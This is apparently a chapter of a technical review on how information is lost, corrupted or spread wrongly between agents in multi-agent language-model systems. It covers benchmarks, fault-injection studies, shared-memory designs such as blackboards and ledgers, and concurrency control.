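One agent's guess can reach the next agent as a stated fact. If the client never specified a date format and the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that the day comes first, it may still write "Date format: day before month". The coder then receives the same message as if the planner had been certain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem its name. Tool calls and fixed fields are especially prone to it because they often have no place to record uncertainty. If a program depends on three independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, there is only a 51% chance that all three are right, but the coder treats each as settled.

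In one set of tests, passing on a signal of uncertainty made the receiving agent less overconfident with every model tested. The researchers propose also passing on part of the sender's internal state, because a single confidence score doesn't explain what the doubt is about. That requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use commercial models usually lack.

A stale copy is harder to recognize because it was once correct. If the coder works from a hand-off that the planner wrote after message 6, it will leave refunds out, even though the client changed its mind before message 12. Comparing the hand-off with message 6 would not reveal the error, because the two match. The coder needs to know when the planner wrote the instruction and whether a newer one exists.

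### What 95% per hand-off comes to

Suppose each hand-off preserves a constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it survives ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

If agents lose a constraint once in every 20 hand-offs, it will be missing by the end of about 40% of runs with ten hand-offs. A developer might never notice a loss this rare in testing. To keep the constraint in 95% of ten-hand-off runs, each hand-off would have to preserve it 99.5% of the time.

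Losses at successive hand-offs are not independent. In the test by Salle and colleagues, the first summary kept about two-thirds of the rules. If every later summary had kept the same share, fewer than 2% would have remained after ten, but about a third did. This is probably because some rules are easier to keep than others, so those that survive the first summary tend to survive the next. For example, if half of all rules always survive and the other half survive each hand-off 90% of the time, the first hand-off preserves 95% on average. After ten hand-offs, 67% remain, compared with about 60% if every hand-off had preserved 95%.

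Constraints can also be lost together. If ten constraints each have an independent 95% chance of surviving a hand-off, all ten reach the next agent only 60% of the time. If they are all in one paragraph that the software keeps 95% of the time and otherwise cuts, the next agent gets all ten when the paragraph is kept and none in the other 5% of cases.

Lost facts sometimes also come back. In Liu's chains, a fact stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time. Because every agent played the game again, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time. At those rates, the share of correct facts should settle near 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, instead of falling towards zero. In the actual notes, it levelled off at about 50%. An agent that only forwards text cannot rediscover missing facts this way.

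### Following marked data through 900 tasks

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, measured losses of this kind directly. Their 900 tasks come from software engineering, the running of computer systems, and data engineering. A model drafted most of them, and two people reviewed each one. The tasks measure four things:

- Instruction decay: how often an agent breaks a firm rule after other agents treat breaking it as normal.
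- Spreading falsehoods: how many later responses rely on a false fact given to one agent at the start.
- Leakage: how much private data from one task turns up in the next.
- Tracer durability: how far a marked identifier, which agents should copy exactly, gets towards the last agent.

| Model | Rule broken | Falsehood adopted | Private data leaked | Tracer durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | 17.7% | 2.6% | 80.3% |
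| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.9% | 20.7% | 4.7% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 40.3% | 4.9% | 62.6% |

All four models are small or older. The differences between them in leakage, and between the top three in falsehoods, could be due to chance, so the table doesn't support a detailed ranking. Falsehoods clearly spread much more often than agents broke rules. In a separate test with Llama, the share of responses that adopted a falsehood rose from 40% for the least plausible claims to 81% for the most plausible.

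The tracers also provide real loss rates to set beside the 5% in the calculation:

| Model | Lost per hand-off, simple chain | Lost per hand-off, merging branches | Would survive ten chain hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 3% | 16% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 33% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% | 0.6% |

The last column assumes independence, so it is only a rough guide. Losses were higher where branches merged because an agent that combines several inputs often drops something that only one of them mentions. In one task, an agent passed on a "Critical Security Constraint" that all software images must come from an approved private registry. The agent that merged this with another input wrote a complete deployment file but left out the restriction.

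Of the 90 runs with merging branches that lost the tracer, 47 lost it at the merge. In another 21, the first agent never included it in a message, so it was not lost in transit.

Mazumder and colleagues attribute 7% to 40% of the variation in tracer durability to topology, depending on the model, and argue that better models can't replace better structure. But they wrote each task for one topology, so they didn't compare topologies on the same task. The choice of model also mattered, as Qwen preserved tracers better with merging branches (81.7%) than GPT-4.1 mini did in a simple chain (75.9%).

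### Faults injected into 29,000 runs

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between agents while keeping the tasks the same. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks covering online shopping, website administration, Reddit, software repairs and office work. The agents used AutoGen with three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B.

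They set up three workflows. In the sequential one, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor both instructs the worker and judges its evidence. The flat workflow is the sequential one plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

The researchers could interfere at three points:

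- Requests: instructions or tool calls needed for the next piece of work.
- Observations: the results that come back from a tool or website.
- Evidence: the worker's findings, on their way to the agent that checks them or decides.

Under these faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. The advantage depended almost entirely on where the fault occurred:

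| Fault | Flat workflow's lead over sequential, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Request not delivered | 0.5 or less |
| Observation not delivered | 0.7 or less |
| Evidence not delivered | 66.5 |
| Evidence altered | 42.3 |

The direct link carries a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so the deciding agent can still get it when the main route fails. If the worker never receives its request, there is no evidence for either route to carry. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected evidence, which is where the direct link helps, so the gap between 53.0% and 3.3% could be much smaller with a different mix of faults. In a smaller test that damaged every route to the evidence, the flat workflow failed all 18 runs.

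Agents can also recover lost information by repeating a step, rather than receiving it by a second route. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs of website administration tasks in which an observation went missing. In 82 of these runs, the agents later fetched another table from the site, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs in which the agents did not fetch another table failed.

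Which fault did the most damage also depended on the task. In the flat workflow, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Evidence with a part missing caused 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repairs to fail. Some of these runs failed without giving a wrong answer, because the scoring could also require proper supporting evidence. One Reddit run gave the correct answer but failed because three evidence fields were missing.

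Among the 8,335 failures with complete logs of whether anything flagged the fault, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing, 76.2% of failures were silent, compared with 26.3% when content was altered and 10.0% when an old message was sent again. No failures were silent when evidence never arrived or arrived too late. An agent waiting for a message can notice that it hasn't come, but a message with a paragraph missing can look complete. The second route hardly helped here, as silent failures occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential ones.

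Switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models fixed only 0.2% to 4.5%. This makes sense when evidence is missing, because no model can recover a fact that none of its inputs contain. However, the study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, which might be better at noticing incomplete evidence and asking for the rest.

Different faults needed different protections. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from zero to 100% when messages went missing or arrived twice, but did little for damaged evidence. Checking evidence for required content and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100% when part was missing, and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence referred to the wrong item. Of 106 failures, the first method alone fixed 67.9% and the second alone fixed the other 32.1%. Fetching the evidence again failed if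 the same fault damaged the new copy. The checks also need a list of what the evidence should contain, which the researchers had for their tasks.

The researchers introduced these faults deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often they occur in practice. When the researchers corrupted data packets on the network, no agent received an altered message as a result. Altered content is therefore more likely to come from the agents and their software than from the network.

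### What the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent guarantee

Developers increasingly connect agents through shared protocols. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to link models with outside tools and data. An MCP server lists its tools, describes the inputs each one accepts, and returns results in a standard form. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and the Linux Foundation now hosts, connects agents from different developers. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do. Other agents send it tasks as text, files or structured data, and it reports whether a task is in progress, finished, failed or waiting for more input.

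A2A and MCP standardize how messages are formatted and delivered, but they don't ensure that the content is complete or true. As Zhou and colleagues note, successful delivery doesn't guarantee that the recipient has valid information. For example, "Write a program that totals spending by month" is a valid A2A message even if it omits the date format. An MCP tool or a typed message in Agent Framework can make the date format a required field, but the software will still accept a wrong format in that field.

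### How one error reaches every agent

The error amplification factors in Google's study of agent teams came from ordinary runs. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead planted an error and tracked it through six frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the work. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where the agents broadcast their messages, the error spread within three steps.

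Their model of the process gives each agent that holds the error a chance $\beta$ of passing it to a reader in each round. An agent that reads $k$ such agents then adopts it with probability

$$1 - (1-\beta)^k.$$

For groups in which every agent writes to every other, the researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.37. At that rate, an agent that reads messages from one affected agent has a 37% chance of adopting the error, and an agent that reads messages from three has a 75% chance. The extra routes that protect true facts therefore also help false ones spread. The results from *AgentCollabBench* fit this trade-off. With all four models, merging branches preserved the fewest tracers and spread the fewest falsehoods, although the effect of topology on falsehoods was statistically clear only for Llama.

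The error could spread easily in this experiment because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which models are trained to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. Text written by an attacker can spread between agents by the same routes as an accidental error.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks built around a supervisor, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent. One that began with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A supervisor that loses useful details when passing information between workers can therefore also keep a worker's mistake from spreading.

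The paper also argues that delaying a correction does more harm, because affected messages had spanned 1.0 rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. That number rises almost by definition when the correction comes later, so it doesn't show that agents resist late corrections more.

As a defence, the researchers added software that splits each message into separate claims and checks them against a record of confirmed ones. It passes on supported claims and returns contradicted ones to the sender for correction. New claims go through with a warning or wait for a further check, depending on the setting. In tests, the fastest setting kept planted falsehoods out of the final result in 89% of runs on average, but in only 58.3% for one type of falsehood in LangGraph. The strictest setting averaged 94% but used 2.7 times as many tokens for each usable result.

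Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. With detection alone, 3.1% of results stayed free of the falsehood, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The further checks relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves. In the bank example, the client's remark is the only source for the date format, so an agent would have to record it before any such check could use it.

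## Shared structured memory in place of dialogue

A record that every agent can read supports checks on messages and can also replace many of them, because each agent can look up what the others have found. Computer scientists built systems like this for speech recognition in the 1970s.

### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Hearsay-II was a speech-understanding system that DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for. It had to deal with sounds that fit several readings, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, followed one reading at a time and backtracked when that reading failed. Hearsay-II kept the competing readings side by side in a common store called a blackboard. The design has three parts:

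- The blackboard holds hypotheses about what the speaker said, arranged in levels.
- Knowledge sources are specialist programs that watch the blackboard. When an entry appears that one of them can work on, it adds hypotheses or revises existing ones.
- A control mechanism chooses which knowledge source runs next.

Suppose a word-recognition program posts both "ice cream" and "I scream" to shared memory for the same half second of sound. A grammar program finds "a bowl of" just before them and raises the score of "ice cream". The two programs never exchange a message, and a developer could add another program without changing either. In a message-passing system, each program has to know where to send its results, and one failed recipient can leave the whole system in an unclear state.

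*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) presented the design as a general framework for coordinating independent processes. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) traced the history of the idea. Linda, a related design from 1985, lets programs leave data in a shared space, where other programs find it by its content.

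Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that this older theory fits language models imperfectly. A model can respond differently to the same input, and its output has no guaranteed format. One agent might record a date format as "UK dates" and another as "DD/MM", and a program that searches for one would miss the other.

### Boards for language models

In a language-model version, the specialists are agents. The software puts all or the relevant part of the board into an agent's input, and the agent returns an addition or a change. A fixed rule, a controlling model or the agents themselves can determine which agent writes next. In the bank example, the rule might call the coder whenever the board lists a requirement without code, and the tester whenever it lists code without a test result.

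The podcast *Why AI Agents Coordinate Better Through a Shared Board Than a Boss* (2026) makes the main case for this design, which is that agents can read one another's findings directly and so avoid the bottleneck of an orchestrator. But a board can grow as long as a transcript, and then someone has to decide which part each agent should read.

Results for systems with shared structured memory are suggestive at best. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that in MAS-FIRE, a study that deliberately introduced faults, shared message pools like MetaGPT's neutralised memory faults and gave a 25% advantage. This is plausible because an agent with a damaged history can reread the pool, but the frameworks in the study also differed in other ways. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, Meiklejohn (2026) reports that a system with a shared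 notebook scored 25% on TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips under several constraints. That system also had an orchestrator, so the score can't be attributed to the notebook alone.

### Magentic-One's two ledgers

Magentic-One, the Microsoft team of five agents whose long logs are so hard to diagnose, combines conversation with a structured record. Its orchestrator keeps two documents. The task ledger covers the whole job and the progress ledger covers the current step. A run goes like this:

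1. The orchestrator fills in the task ledger under four headings: facts the user gave, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then writes a plan.
2. Before each step, it fills in the progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the task finished? Are the agents going round in circles? Are they making progress? Which agent should act next? What should that agent do?
3. The chosen agent browses the web, reads files, writes code or runs it, and reports back in the conversation.
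4. If the agents repeat themselves or stall too often, the orchestrator revises the facts and the plan in the task ledger, clears the agents' histories and starts again.
5. When the progress ledger says that the task is finished, the orchestrator writes the final answer.

The heading for guesses is a good idea because most fixed formats have no separate place for uncertainty. Answering the same questions at every step also targets two of the most common failures in MAST, repeating steps and not recognising when a task is finished. But only the orchestrator writes in the ledgers, and it gets the other agents' findings from their messages, so a fact that the web-browsing agent leaves out of its report won't reach either ledger.

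The Microsoft researchers tested the ledgers by replacing the orchestrator with a simpler one based on AutoGen's group chat, and performance on GAIA fell by 31%. This change also removed the planning, the loop detection and the explicit instructions to agents, so the drop reflects the value of the whole procedure more than the value of the ledgers themselves.

### Silo-Bench: messages or files

Silo-Bench compares messages with a shared store on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the data for 30 algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents. In the simplest problem, each agent holds some of the numbers and all of them have to report the largest. Harder ones include sorting a list and finding the connected parts of a network. The agents have up to 100 rounds and communicate in one of three ways:

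- Direct messages: an agent chooses a recipient and writes to it.
- Broadcast: every message goes to all the agents.
- Shared store: agents list, read, write and delete files in a common space. If two agents write to the same file name, the later version replaces the earlier one.

With three models and six group sizes, this made 1,620 experiments. The table shows the average share of agents that submitted the right answer:

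| Model | Broadcast | Direct messages | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

The store came last with DeepSeek and second with the other two models. Averaged over all three, direct messages scored 23.2%, broadcasts 19.8% and the store 19.0%. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that the store consistently underperforms, which is too strong, since it beat broadcasts with two of the three models. They ran each configuration once, so small differences may be due to chance. GPT-OSS agents wrote less text with the store, 213 tokens per round compared with 580 with direct messages.

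The results also varied between tasks. When DeepSeek agents had to divide work evenly, they succeeded 63% of the time with the store, 32% with broadcasts and 3% with direct messages. When they had to calculate an average, they succeeded 46% of the time with the store and 99% with broadcasts. The store was the outright best method on only four of the 30 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues blame the agents' reasoning about shared state, because the agents exchanged about as much information through the store as through broadcasts. The design of the store may also matter. Agents receive broadcasts automatically but have to decide to open a file. They also have to invent the file names and formats, and if two of them save their subtotals as "total", one overwrites the other. Silo-Bench's store is therefore shared but barely structured, and its results are weak evidence about a record whose fields a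 developer has laid out in advance, like the table for the bank program.

Many of the failures had little to do with how agents exchanged information. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, agents submitted an answer too early 37.2% of the time, gave conflicting answers 29.9% of the time, and miscalculated despite having all the data 28.6% of the time. These categories overlap. One agent in a group of 100 submitted after hearing from only 28 others. A single GPT-OSS agent with all the data did better than the groups at every group size. On the hardest set of tasks, with enough data for 50 agents, the single agent was right 26.7% of the time, while the groups were never right.

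*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three methods on sorting alone, with each agent holding one segment of the list. Success fell sharply as the number of agents grew. The agents had trouble with shared state, agreeing on conventions and stopping at the same time. In Silo-Bench's own sorting task, DeepSeek agents succeeded 33% of the time with broadcasts and 20% with either of the other methods, so the store again showed no sign of an advantage.

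Yang and colleagues then added a procedure in which agents exchange information about the overall data early and verify the result before a single final submission. The procedure helped most with the shared store, which fits the idea that agents need to agree on a format before a store is much use. This doesn't mean the store was the best of the three.

### When correct agents produce a wrong whole

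Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, asks when a team must fail even though none of its members makes a mistake. Let $x$ be a possible state of the world, $\Omega(x)$ what the agents observe in that state, and $C(x)$ the set of actions that are valid in it. Heng proves that a fixed rule for choosing actions can always be right if and only if, for every observation $y$,

$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset.$$

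All the states that look the same to the agents must share at least one valid action. In the bank example, a coder without the client's remark can't meet this condition, because the two date orders look the same but need different programs. If $k$ look-alike cases each need a different action, choosing at random guarantees at best a one-in-$k$ chance of being right.

The theorem leaves two ways to avoid failure. First, if the coder is allowed to ask the client, asking is valid in both cases, so the condition holds. Second, the team as a whole may already have the information, as in the bank example, where the planner knows the date format. Heng counts such a failure as a communication fault that a better procedure could fix.

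A team can also fail when every agent has the information it needs but that information is inconsistent between agents. Suppose a design agent gives the length of a 1-metre beam as 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and gets 40. A cost agent converts 40 inches back and gets 1.016 metres. Each figure looks plausible, and the error shows only when someone follows the conversions all the way round the loop. Checks between pairs of agents are sufficient if their shared information forms a tree, as it does in a chain of planner, coder and tester, but they can miss a contradiction if it forms a loop.

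Limits that apply to a whole team cause similar trouble. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each spends 6, each is within the limit by its own count, but together they have spent 12.

### Putting something in charge of the budget

Heng tested the budget problem on a task from TeamBench, in which a planner, an executor and a verifier could run 20 commands between them. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and each version had five runs:

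| Version | Runs that exceeded 20 commands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The zeros were guaranteed because the software refused any 21st command. Seeing the total was not enough to keep teams within the 20-command limit, though it lowered the median from 70 commands to 29. The refusals didn't slow the work. Average progress was 0.874 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary team. In an earlier attempt, software that counted a different quantity from the one the task scored had no effect.

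In another experiment, the agent had to name the latest version of a setting from a log of 60 changes. With the last change hidden, three answers were equally possible, and GPT-6 Sol got 12 to 17 of 40 tasks right however long it reasoned. Adding a reviewer agent or taking a majority vote didn't help. When given one sentence stating the current version, the model got all 40 right. Heng built the tasks so that nobody could do better than guess without that sentence, so the low scores prove little, but the perfect score shows that the model was capable of the task.

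Splitting information between agents also created errors. Each agent matched terms between two of several vocabularies. In nine of 40 tasks, their combined matches implied that two different terms in one vocabulary meant the same thing. A single agent that saw all the vocabularies made no such errors. Checks on each pair found none of the nine conflicts. A check of the whole network removed them all, but the agents deleted 47 matches in the process, and the average F1 score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

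In tests where an ordinary tool, such as a version check or a quota, already covered the state in question, it did as well as Heng's software. A developer may need only a counter that can reject an action.

### Two agents writing at once

Suppose the coder and the planner each load the whole table for the bank program. The coder marks the crash as fixed and saves its copy. The planner then changes the entry for refunds and saves its own copy, which still lists the crash as open. The second save erases the coder's change without giving either agent an error, a problem database engineers call a lost update.

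*Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent communication failures are actually concurrency problems such as lost updates. Lost updates do occur, but the paper overstates how common they are. It attributes all the failures in MAST's inter-agent category to outdated or inconsistent state, although the largest failure mode in that category doesn't require a second agent.

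The traditional remedy is a lock, which makes other agents wait until the first has finished. A database holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes between reading an entry and changing it while the others wait, as Cursor's agents did for their shared file. Two agents can also deadlock, each waiting for an entry that the other has locked.

The usual alternative is to let agents work freely and have the software check version numbers at the end. If an entry has changed since the agent read it, the software rejects the agent's work and the agent starts again. Restarting wastes little work in a database, but an agent may lose many minutes of reasoning.

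Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured both remedies on ten sets of tasks in which agents often got in each other's way. With no coordination at all, only 13% of trials passed. The speeds below are relative to running the agents one after another:

| Method | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version check, then restart | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83× the tokens |
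| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× the tokens |

Locking therefore removed almost all the benefit of working in parallel, and restarting was slower than running the agents in turn. Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, notifies an agent when something it has read has changed. The agent then decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. If changes happened in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them using a reverse action that each tool registers beforehand, then reapplies them. Its results were within 5% of those from running the agents in turn.

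CoAgent relies on agents to judge whether a change matters, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, got this wrong in 5% of trials. CoAgent also requires actions that can be undone, which excludes actions such as emailing a customer.

Agents that each keep a copy of the record need a way to tell which copy is newer. Meiklejohn (2026) points out in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* that databases have long used version vectors for this, and that ChatDev has no equivalent. A version vector counts each writer's changes. If one copy has the planner's first two changes and the coder's first, its vector is (2, 1), and a copy at (1, 1) is older. A copy at (1, 2) is neither older nor newer, which means the two agents have been working separately. Comparing the vectors reveals this conflict but not which change is right, so someone has to reconcile the copies.

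### Acting on an old value

Agents can cause problems even if they never write to the same entry. In one run that Lyu and colleagues recorded, agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and agent B had to make a trial copy of one of those services.

1. Agent A listed the faulty services.
2. Agent B checked which version its service was running, and found the faulty one.
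3. Agent B created the trial copy with that version.
4. Agent A repaired the services on its list, which didn't include the new copy.

Both agents reported success and left a faulty copy ready for real users. If either had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. Giving the agents separate things to edit, a common precaution, wouldn't have helped, because the problem was outdated information.

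Version checks catch this only if the software has a record of everything an agent relied on. Heng notes that such a record is hard to keep for language models, because a figure the agent read five turns ago may have influenced what it does now. In a simulated telephone company, Heng changed a customer's data after the agent had read it. With checks on company policy alone, the agent acted on the old figure in all 10 runs and never looked it up again unprompted. When the software also recorded what the agent had read, the agent never acted on the old figure. Those runs don't show how often data changes at a bad moment in practice, because Heng arranged the changes.

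### Entries that are wrong, missing or unread

A shared record can spread a mistake as easily as a fact. If the planner wrongly enters "month before day", the coder and the tester will both follow it, and the tests will pass. Databases address this problem with provenance, a record of who wrote an entry and what it was based on. In *CoordX Types* (2026), a system for shared records, each entry carries a digital signature that every participant can check. The signature proves who wrote the entry, but not that it is true. A link to the client's own words would be more useful to the tester, but only if the tester follows it.

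Checking provenance does work well when a source has been replaced. In eight simulated cases, Heng reissued a source document as a new revision with the same value. Checks of the value alone accepted work based on the old revision in all eight cases, while checks that also covered where the value came from accepted it in none.

The record may also lack a field for important information. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects in which the rules changed two or three times, for instance to require special approval for hazardous materials. When the record kept its original fields and the software kept the old rules, the result was 3,961 invalid approvals. When the software applied the new rules to the same fields, it blocked 2,618 valid actions because it could no longer tell which ones were allowed.

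Heng's remedy is to search for two situations that look identical in the record but call for different decisions, then add the lowest-cost field that distinguishes them. This removed all the errors at 28% of the cost of exposing every available field, but the search can only choose from fields that someone has listed. In 50 of the projects, the company froze all purchases and no field recorded the freeze, so the software could report only that the problem was unresolved. A free-text field could hold unforeseen information, such as the client's remark about dates, but an agent would again have to decide that it was worth writing down.

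Finally, agents may not read the record, or may read it and ignore it. Database design offers little help, because ordinary programs use whatever values they retrieve and so don't have this problem. Software can put the current values into an agent's input at every turn, but this uses tokens and doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on them. Most of the TeamBench teams that could see their running total still exceeded the limit. Having software reject invalid actions is more reliable, but it works only for rules that a program can check.

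### Sending internal states instead of text

Some researchers want agents to exchange the results of a model's own processing instead of messages or records. When a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, the same data that providers keep for prompt caching. Normally each agent has to process a shared text itself. In *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use, so the second model can skip processing the text. In one pairing, with a 32,000-token text, this was 10.7 times faster.

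On HiddenBench, agents that exchanged caches averaged 30.6% after 15 rounds, and agents that exchanged text averaged 29.2%. This small difference is to be expected if the main problem is that agents don't mention what they know, because a faster channel doesn't change what they choose to send.

The conversion also loses detail. On GSM8K's word problems, all six pairings of models scored lower than with text, by 1 to 31 percentage points. Such losses would be hard for a person to trace because a KV cache is a large array of numbers. A developer can read the text that the first agent processed but not the version that reached the second. Methods that skip text altogether would leave even less to inspect, and studies such as MAST depend on human-readable logs.
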